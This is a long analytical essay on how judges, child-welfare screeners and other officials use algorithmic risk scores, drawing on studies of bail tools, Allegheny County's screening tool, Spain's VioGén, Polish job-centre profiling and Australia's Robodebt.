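The mid-Atlantic study can't show whether giving judges the scores helped, because all of its judges had them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). They analysed 1,891 first arrests that came before a single judge, who chose between cash bail and a signature bond (release on a promise to return, with no money paid in advance). The judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in about half of the cases, selected at random. In the rest, the researchers knew the recommendation but the judge didn't.

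| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

The judge agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation, so most of the agreement in this court isn't evidence that the judge relied on the tool. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. It barely changed how often the judge set cash bail, which suggests that the advice mostly affected which defendants the judge set it for.

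These changes did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The researchers counted two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and giving a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again. The first kind is hard to measure because of the selective labels problem, since nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

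Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose it produces two similar groups of 1,000 defendants, and in each group the same unknown number, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these N people without the tool and to 620 with it. Needless cash bail therefore falls from N − 600 cases to N − 620, a drop of 20 whatever N is.

This works only if the tool had no influence on cases where the judge didn't see it. A judge who sees hundreds of scored reports might learn how the formula works and apply it from memory in other cases, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The researchers assume this did not happen and cite evidence from their earlier analysis that is consistent with the assumption.

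They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The range still showed clearly that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. It did not show a clear reduction in the number of people released and then arrested again.

Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad one thinks needless bail is. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. Below that, the data didn't show which was better. In the 2024 version of the paper, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The tool was not clearly better than the judge at any weighting the researchers tried.

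They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model, giving it the facts that go into the assessment. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and recommended needless bail more often. It is now several generations out of date, so this result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

The interim results cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. They are still evidence against the idea that judges will decide better when they see a validated score.

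### How both studies can be right

An algorithm did better than most judges who overrode it in the mid-Atlantic city, but a judge did better than a tool in Dane County. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrasting results.

The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool and updated it several times using data on local defendants, whereas the Public Safety Assessment uses the same points everywhere and only its table of recommendations is local.

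That table may account for much of the tool's poor results in Dane County. The tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%. A stricter rule usually produces more needless bail, even if the predictions behind it are good. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the recommendations as the county issued them. Their comparison is more useful to a county considering adopting both the predictions and the table, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the predictions.

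A trial of the same assessment in Utah shows how much local rules and judges matter. Imai and colleagues report that the judges there were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of cases where they did not see the tool's recommendation, they set cash bail although the tool recommended release without bail. The share fell to 46.1% in cases where they saw the recommendation. They released someone against the tool's advice in only about 5% of cases. Dane County's judge departed from the same scoring system in the opposite direction.

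The two studies also differed in the decisions and outcomes they examined. The mid-Atlantic study compared people released before trial with people who stayed in jail, and counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. The Dane County study compared cash bail with a signature bond, whether or not the defendant then got out, and looked at each outcome separately. A defendant who paid cash bail and went home would count as released in the first study but would be grouped with everyone else given cash bail in the second.

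The judges may also have had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and that the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who learns more at the hearing has a better chance of improving on the score.

The mid-Atlantic study covered 62 judges and the Dane County study only one. If about one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a trial with a single judge may happen to include one of them, and other counties could not use the result to predict how well their own judges would do. Comparing the Dane County judge's decisions with a rule that selected the riskiest 25% of defendants by score, instead of the 36% that the county's table selected, would help to show whether the judge predicted better or the table was just too strict.

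## How child-welfare staff use a risk score that is sometimes wrong

For about two and a half years, a software fault in Allegheny County showed child-welfare staff the wrong risk scores in some cases. Researchers later compared the staff's decisions with the scores staff should have seen. The fault came close to an experiment that would be unethical to run on purpose, in which officials are given false scores to see whether they follow them.

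### From the hotline call to a decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation of every allegation of abuse, so the score plays no part in those cases. Staff choose whether to investigate the other referrals, which mostly concern neglect. These other referrals made up 85% of those that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

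A screener spends about half an hour on each call, including the report. The screener questions the caller, looks up the people involved in the county's linked database and then runs the tool. The tool uses birth records and the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county services, but not race. It scores every child in the home but shows the screener only the highest score, which is partly why the average score on screen is about 13 out of 20.

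Before 2016, screeners could read the same records but had little guidance on how to use them. In a 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that staff used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and dismiss one in four of the highest-risk ones. The tool's own scores define "risk" here, so these figures show that staff disagreed with the tool, but not whether they were wrong.

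If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software defaults to "investigate". The screener then needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the referral. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, a "low-risk protocol" notice appears and the default is to dismiss, but the screener can choose to investigate without special approval. All other referrals come with a number and no default. Until the county added the low-risk default in 2018, the only default was the high-risk one, which staff called a "mandatory screen-in" although supervisors could override it.

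The investigator who visits the family works in a different office and never sees the score.

### The faulty scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model with facts about each family. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a parent who had been jailed several times as if they had never been jailed. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct. Screeners didn't know about the fault, which the county fixed in February 2019.

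De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. They used 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, which included 19 months before the launch. Staff investigated around 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but among referrals whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory screen-in, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

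Overall, staff's decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, better than the scores on the screen. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30% of referrals if the score was correct or too high, and almost 60% if it was too low.

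Among referrals that should have been mandatory, the chance of an investigation was about the same whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Staff do not seem to have relied on the score in these cases. This does not show that they spotted the errors, because the family's file still held the correct facts, and a screener who read it and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern.

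In general, child-welfare staff relied somewhat on the risk score. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared referrals with similar allegations and families, and found that each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. A ten-point difference would therefore correspond to a rise of about 8 percentage points, which is noticeable but far from deference.

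Staff were much better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that screeners may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly, and that overestimates may be harder to detect.

The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard for judging the original ones, because some facts about a case change after the call, such as which adult is the suspected perpetrator. If investigations turned up facts that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low in the cases that staff had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros, but the changes could make the screeners look somewhat more perceptive than they were.

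The investigators' decisions are some evidence that the screeners chose well. Among investigated referrals shown with a score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

### Experienced and newer screeners

All the screeners De-Arteaga and colleagues studied could consult the original records, and many had learned the job without a score. The researchers wondered whether screeners hired later would be as good at working around a faulty score.

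Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the score's launch, with 16 junior screeners who started after it. (Another 49 people worked on a temporary basis.) Senior screeners were more likely to investigate at any given score. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely. For them, each extra point was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

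Yet junior screeners compensated for faulty scores just as well as senior ones. When the displayed score was too low and there was no mandatory label, the chance of an investigation was higher than for a correct score by about 15 percentage points among junior screeners and 14 among senior ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the junior screeners also had the original records and supervisors reviewed their recommendations, so an office that showed its staff only the score could not expect the same result.

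### What workers say the score leaves out

A screener can accept a score as a fair summary of a family's past and still think it has little bearing on today's call. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and to particular risk factors and did not account for context. They rarely changed a decision to fit the score, though Wildeman found no sign that they opposed algorithms on principle.

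Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed call screeners in Allegheny for a 2022 study, which the county's review summarises. The screeners used details of the allegation to infer what was happening in the home and why, which helped them decide whether to rely on the score. An old drug conviction might matter much more if the caller describes a parent passed out on the sofa than if the complaint is about a broken boiler.

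Screeners also told Kawakami and colleagues that they didn't know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different information to see what would change. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Agreement with the score doesn't prove trust here either, since screeners may sometimes agree to avoid the paperwork.

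In an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues in 2018, screeners rated each referral for risk and for the severity of the threat to the child's safety. Their decisions followed these ratings more closely than they followed the score. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins, less than the 34% that De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply for a different set of cases.

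Screeners have little chance to learn whether they were right. Before the tool arrived, they found out what happened to a family after the call only in rare cases where a child died or nearly died, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

### What the evaluations found

The county commissioned two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

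| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions to investigate, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate dismissals, all children | 85.0% | 84.3% |

The gain in investigations was almost entirely among white children. The small drop in accurate dismissals could be chance.

In a before-and-after comparison, an existing trend can look like an effect of the tool, so the researchers also fitted a line to the monthly figures from before the launch and looked for a break when the tool was introduced. The accuracy of decisions to investigate jumped by about 10 percentage points and then fell by about half a point a month. At that rate, much of the gain would have gone within a year and a half, although accuracy had also been drifting down before the launch. The jump may not be due to the tool alone, because the county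 made other changes at about the same time, including which young children had to receive a home visit and how much say screeners had in the recommendation.

The tool was meant partly to make decisions more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in how much the 11 screeners with enough referrals to compare differed in accuracy or in how often they investigated. With so few screeners, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

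Rittenhouse and colleagues examined racial gaps in 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before staff had the tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. It shrank most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, from about 9 points to about 3 after the researchers allowed for differences between the referrals. Most of these referrals had a default of "investigate", so the default may have done more than the score to narrow the gap. The gap stayed narrower in this group, but the overall gap dropped sharply in the first year and then widened again.

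To study removals, the researchers used abuse allegations as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them regardless of the score. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%. This result is less certain because it is significant only at the 10% level.

Two of the three authors built the tool and have interests in a company that does similar work. The results may still be right, but the estimates have changed over time. In 2022 the Associated Press obtained an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no significant effect on racial gaps in investigations. The estimated reduction among the highest-risk referrals was 83% in a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues and 65% in the 2026 article.

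Another team at Carnegie Mellon University reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), they found that the tool's scores flagged 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect for mandatory investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, which reduced the disparity. The county dismissed the research as hypothetical and far removed from how its staff used the tool.

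Both findings can be true because the Carnegie Mellon team compared the tool alone with staff who could override it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't. The default may have led the county to investigate high-risk white families it would once have dismissed, while staff overrode some of the flags on Black families. If so, removing the override could undo part of the gain that the county credits to the tool.

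### Families, critics and Oregon

Parents in Allegheny County cannot see their scores, and neither can their lawyers. Robin Frank, who defends parents in the county's family court, told the Associated Press that families should have access to everything in their file. She recalled a judge demanding a family's score and the county resisting, saying it didn't want to influence the proceedings. She also remembered a case from around 2018, which ended in foster care, in which she heard a social worker discuss the mother's score in court. County officials said they could not imagine how that could have happened.

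Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, opposes giving parents their scores because she fears it would discourage them from seeking help. Her worry has some basis, because the county knows much more about families who use public services than about those who pay for private ones. The manager of the call screeners acknowledged that this raises the scores of the people the county serves. A mother who gets drug treatment through a public programme, for example, may leave a record that a richer mother in a private clinic does not. Later versions of the tool leave out welfare payments and food stamps. Counties don't have to keep scores secret. In Colorado, Douglas County said it would share them with families who asked, and Larimer County planned to do so if it adopted its tool.

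Dalton argued more broadly that staff must make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with very imperfect information, and that lawyers and a judge examine the evidence before any child goes into care. Critics reply that an investigation is itself a serious intrusion and is the step that exposes a family to removal.

In 2018, Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny's, and did not share its scores with families either. The state stopped using it in 2022 after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California had already abandoned plans for a similar tool, partly for the same reason. Neither decision shows whether frontline staff found the scores accurate.

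Allegheny County's Department of Human Services was still using its tool in October 2026, according to its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which presents the tool as a support for professional judgement. The page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home.

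### When a tool predicts the agency's own decisions

When a child-welfare agency predicts that it will remove a child, its response to the prediction can help cause the removal, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

Suppose a worthless score divides 200 families living in identical conditions into 100 with high scores and 100 with low ones. Staff trust the score, so they investigate 70 of the high-scoring families and 30 of the low-scoring ones. Investigators remove a child from one in ten of the homes they visit, whatever the score, which makes 7 removals in the high-scoring group and 3 in the low-scoring group. Checking the scores against removals would then give an AUC of about 0.61, not far below that of the weakest pretrial tool, even though the score contains no information.

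Checking only the families that staff investigated would show that this score doesn't predict removal, because the removal rate among them is 10% in both groups. This is the right comparison for Allegheny's model, which is meant to predict what would happen if the county investigated, but it can't show how well the score works for the families staff dismissed (the selective labels problem). Hiding the score from investigators also helps, since an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might search harder for reasons to remove the child.

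These precautions don't make removal a neutral measure of danger. The model learned from the county's past removals, so if investigators were quicker to remove children from families with long official records, it would learn to give those families high scores. It would then predict removals accurately as long as investigators kept doing so. A referral also adds to the family's record, which can raise its score the next time someone calls.

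A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, as when an investigation gets a struggling father into treatment and the child stays safely at home.

The first version of the tool also estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The county has less control over this outcome than over removal, since the person who reports is often a teacher, doctor or relative. The county dropped it because repeated reports can reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is closer to what staff care about, but the agency plays a large part in deciding whether it happens.

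The same difficulty affects the evaluations. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a dismissal as a mistake if the child went into foster care within six months. These mistakes fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The researchers acknowledge that removal decisions can be wrong or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a comparison over time is still informative. That is reasonable if investigators err equally often with every kind of family, but less convincing if they err more often with families who have thick files, because the tool affects how many of those families they visit.

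A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, was a better test because it used an outcome that the agency doesn't decide. Workers there discussed referrals as a group, and one of them looked up the score and read it aloud. *Better Together?* (2025) explains that the researchers randomised by household, so a family in the control group would still have no score if someone reported it again. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the scores reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other important parts of the allegation, so it may have helped even when they did not follow it.

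The hospital-injury data from Larimer are stronger evidence that a score can protect children than any count of removals, but Larimer differs from Allegheny. Its tool gave workers information but had no high-risk default like Allegheny's. Only 4% of the children involved with Larimer's agency were Black, whereas about half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child. Counting hospital injuries also misses much of the neglect that Allegheny's screeners deal with. In its 2024 review, Allegheny County said it still had to evaluate the tool's effect on child safety.

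## Why some officials follow a tool whatever its record

Spanish police officers who assess domestic-violence cases keep the computer's risk level about 95% of the time. Staff in Polish job centres changed the computer's classification of unemployed people in fewer than 1% of cases. Many American judges, by contrast, reject pretrial recommendations more often than they accept them. There is little sign that the Spanish and Polish officials accepted their tools' results because the predictions were better, so the explanation probably lies in the officials' jobs.

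### VioGén, Polish profiling and Robodebt

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to follow cases of violence by men against their partners and former partners. By January 2025 the police had used it for more than 7.1 million risk assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form about the incident and the people involved, and a formula assigns one of five risk levels. Spain's Ministerio de Igualdad lists them as "not appreciated", low, medium, high and extreme, each with its own police measures. At the lowest levels officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

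AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave the same figure a decade later in a New York Times investigation, republished in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have been repeating the old number.

By 2014 officers had been using the risk forms for seven years, with little evidence to base their confidence on. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a Spanish book about the forms, describes how experts set out to revise them in 2014 and 2015. One reason the experts gave for a new study was that Spain had no national research on which warning signs were linked to further violence, or how much weight each deserved.

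Later figures are hard to interpret. The Star reports that about 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% of those at low risk said they had been harmed again, so the rate at least rose with the assessed risk. It also reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, 55 of the women had been placed at one of the two lowest levels. Judging that figure requires knowing what share of all assessed women were at those levels. If it was 90%, the other 10% would account for 43 of the 98 killings and would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as the rest. The formula also wasn't designed to predict killings. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) notes that the version it analysed estimated the risk of any further violence, however serious.

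Outsiders have had trouble checking the system more closely. The ministry's psychologist declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free confidential audit several times from 2018, but the ministry did not accept. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes how Eticas tried to reverse-engineer the system instead.

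Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A job-centre clerk asked each person 24 questions, and software used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from work, could get very little. Clerks were allowed to change a profile but, according to official figures, did so in only 0.58% of cases.

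A Polish profiling tool sorted unemployed people by the kind of help they should receive. It did not estimate their chances of finding a job, so clerks had no obvious outcome to check it against. Clerks rarely changed its results, which Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system, attributed to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not set out in law what data it could use, and the government abolished it in 2019.

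Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian programme popularly known as Robodebt claimed back welfare payments. It did more than advise officials, because in many cases no official examined the debt before the government demanded the money. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

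Suppose a woman had no work for 13 fortnights of the year, claimed benefits and correctly reported earning nothing. She then found a job and earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The software averages her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight on benefits. She receives a bill for A$2,600 although she owes nothing.

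In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and from 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department kept averaging without appealing against his decisions.

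### Defaults, workload and written reasons

In Spain and Poland the computer's answer stood unless an official acted to change it. Under Robodebt it was the public who had to act, and anyone who failed to reply got the averaged figure. Defaults are powerful partly because people often leave them in place without forming an opinion. But a default is not enough to produce 95% acceptance. Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for most defendants, and the median judge still overrode it in most of those cases. Kentucky judges had the standing to override the default and could do so with very little effort. Overriding is harder for a junior clerk with a supervisor and a queue of people waiting.

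A heavy workload makes it harder for officials to disagree with a tool, because disagreeing takes time to think. In Spain, it can also create more work. An officer who raises a woman's risk level commits the police to more protection, because every level carries compulsory measures. An audit account in the AI Incident Database reports that officers raised the level in only 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. The auditors' sample was not representative, but the pattern is plausible, because an officer who is worried about a woman scored as low risk may also know that nobody is free to make the extra visits.

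Being busy can also make a score more attractive to an official who doubts it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in 2022 and 2023 in four large American criminal courts, where hearings typically lasted about five minutes. One judge said that when he had time, he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed, but that the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. Another judge paid attention only to very high and very low scores.

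A duty to give written reasons for overriding a tool leaves a record of each override. Polish clerks had to record a justification for changing a computer-generated profile, but not for accepting one. If the case later went wrong, an investigator would find the clerk's name and reasoning attached to a change, but only the computer's result if the clerk had accepted the profile. Written reasons are still worth requiring because they discourage careless or prejudiced overrides and help developers see where a tool is failing. An agency could get the same benefits with less pressure to conform by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the tool.

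Like Virginia's pretrial officers, a Polish clerk could have changed the result without a formal override, by rephrasing a question or recording a doubtful answer generously. This would appear as acceptance in the official figures, so the 0.58% may understate how often clerks disagreed with the tool.

### Blame, and a test of it in Kentucky

An official who follows a bad recommendation can point to the tool. One who rejects a good recommendation has no such defence. Suppose an official must either follow or depart, one choice will turn out to be a mistake, and everyone will find out which. A mistake made by following the tool costs the official 2 units of blame, and one made by departing costs 10. If p is the official's estimate of the chance that following is the mistake, departing is worthwhile only if

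2p > 10(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 83%. An official who is 80% sure that the tool is wrong will still follow it. If the two mistakes carried equal blame, the official would depart at anything above 50%.

Kentucky's law let Albright test whether recommendations change decisions for reasons unrelated to prediction. Judges there decided on bail by telephone in a few minutes, after a pretrial officer described the case. Before June 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The new law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made none for high-risk ones. Officers still calculated the level the same way. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk".

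Judges already had the risk levels, so this recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations matter only because they tell judges about risk. If recommendations also make some mistakes less harmful to the judge, decisions should have become more lenient for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for the rest.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges did not require money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

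She then compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, where a defendant with 13 points got the recommendation and one with 14 did not. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. The word "high" may have alarmed judges, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

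The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they had not previously heard. Albright estimated how common this was by comparing defendants just below and just above the boundary between low and moderate risk. Both groups got the same recommendation, so a gap between them should reflect only the label. The gap was 9.9 points after the law, when judges always heard the label, and 7.9 points before it. The earlier gap was 80% as large, so judges had probably already been using the labels in about 80% of cases.

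The possible error is limited, because the label could have accounted for at most the whole of the old 6.5-percentage-point gap. If only 80% of cases produced that gap, the label's full effect was at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 percentage points. Judges newly heard the label in 20% of cases, which could have added up to 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 percentage points. The recommendation alone therefore raised the rate of leniency by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges had been lenient with 16% of defendants at 14 points, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

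As a further check, Albright examined people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without a formula that such people are low risk. Even so, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. Before the law took effect, if a judge released someone who then committed a crime, the judge took the blame alone. Afterwards, she said in an interview for *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), some of the blame could go to the legislature.

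The study is strong evidence that recommendations affect decisions without improving predictions. It is weaker evidence that blame is the reason, because Albright had no measure of how much blame judges expected. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's view of acceptable risk, or chosen leniency because it had become the easy option. Judges facing re-election are more likely to follow advice to detain when the vote is close. This supports the blame explanation, though the finding concerns harsh recommendations and other courts.

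Another hint comes from the 2024 version of Albright's paper, which found that the recommendation increased leniency by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants, mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it. Albright suggested that these judges expected less political cover. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural, and the 2025 version omits these results.

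Even mistaken recommendations can influence officials. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence under official guidelines. Errors in both directions, too high and too low, affected the sentences judges gave.

### Following the advice one already agrees with

Many of the judges Esthappan interviewed worried about the press. Judges in one county had a name for the fear that a decision would put them in the next day's newspaper. A risk score could ease that worry. One judge said he used the score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and he did not: "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification". He would explain that the law and the score guided his decision.

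Judges in the same courts often opened a hearing by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When the score was inconvenient, they said "despite" it and gave their own view of the case. Esthappan watched one judge interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing a low score and order the defendant detained, because the case involved a gun with an extended magazine. The judge may have been right about the danger, since the tool did not count weapons. A researcher who read only the transcripts of hearings where judges cited the score would greatly overestimate its influence.

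Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to justify punishment. The judge with the reluctant victim did the reverse, so a safer conclusion may be that judges used scores to support whichever decision they expected to be hard to defend. The evidence is also judges' own accounts, from interviews with fewer than half of the 61 judges assigned to these hearings. Esthappan did not measure how the scores affected their decisions.

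Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes and discounting it when it does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the second experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone if it fitted a stereotype of the person's ethnic group. The effect was about the same whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants.

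The researchers think a recent scandal may explain the civil servants' results. Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Civil servants who took part soon afterwards may have been unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is possible, but the researchers suggested it after seeing the results. For now, the experiments are better evidence of selective adherence among the general public than among officials.

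None of the three experiments found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert when other information contradicted the advice. This counts against the idea that officials follow a tool's advice because it comes from a computer. A Spanish officer might be just as reluctant to contradict a written assessment from a senior colleague.

### Whether human oversight catches bad decisions

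Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes VioGén as likely to fall into that category. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 human oversight policies in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people mostly can't do the checking required of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable and lets agencies and developers pass responsibility to frontline staff.

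Some experiments support Green's view of people's abilities. Lee and colleagues cite one by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention matters most. They also cite laboratory work by Green and Chen in which seeing a risk score changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. Someone who sees a score may therefore predict more accurately and still make a decision the policy's designers did not want.

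But staff sometimes catch errors when they have information of their own and know how to use it. Allegheny's call screeners compensated for many of the scores that a software fault had made too low. Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University in which advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in an estimated two-thirds of their interventions.

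Independent information isn't always enough to make officials depart from a tool's score, though. Spanish officers also meet the woman and hear her story, but they seldom raise her score. If they do, their colleagues have to provide more protection, whereas when an Allegheny screener sends a family for investigation, a different office makes the visit.

Officials can also make a tool's rating less accurate by changing it. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes the case of a Spanish woman who had reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", one level lower, without making further inquiries. In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her adequately.

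Robodebt shows another limit of checking cases one at a time. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that the programme was creating false debts and warned senior managers in 2017. But the fault was in the rule that the software applied to everyone. An officer who corrected one averaged debt would have left hundreds of thousands of others in place, and frontline staff had no power to stop the averaging. Individual overrides are best suited to errors that vary from case to case, such as a missing prison record, whereas someone with authority over the whole programme has to change a bad rule.

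Green proposes instead that agencies show, before they adopt a tool, that it is suitable and that their planned oversight works, and then open that evidence to public review. This would probably have stopped Robodebt, whose legal basis could not have survived an honest review. It is less clear that it would have improved on Allegheny's arrangements. An evaluation before launch could hardly have tested for a fault that nobody knew about, and the screeners' judgement protected some children in the meantime. The evidence supports keeping human checks, but a government should not count them as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors they catch.

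### What a high acceptance rate shows

If Spanish officers raise 5 scores in every 100, they can correct at most 5 underestimates in every 100 cases, however good their judgement. So a high acceptance rate helps predict how many of a tool's errors will reach the public. Small changes to the formula will also probably have large effects, because few officials will undo them.

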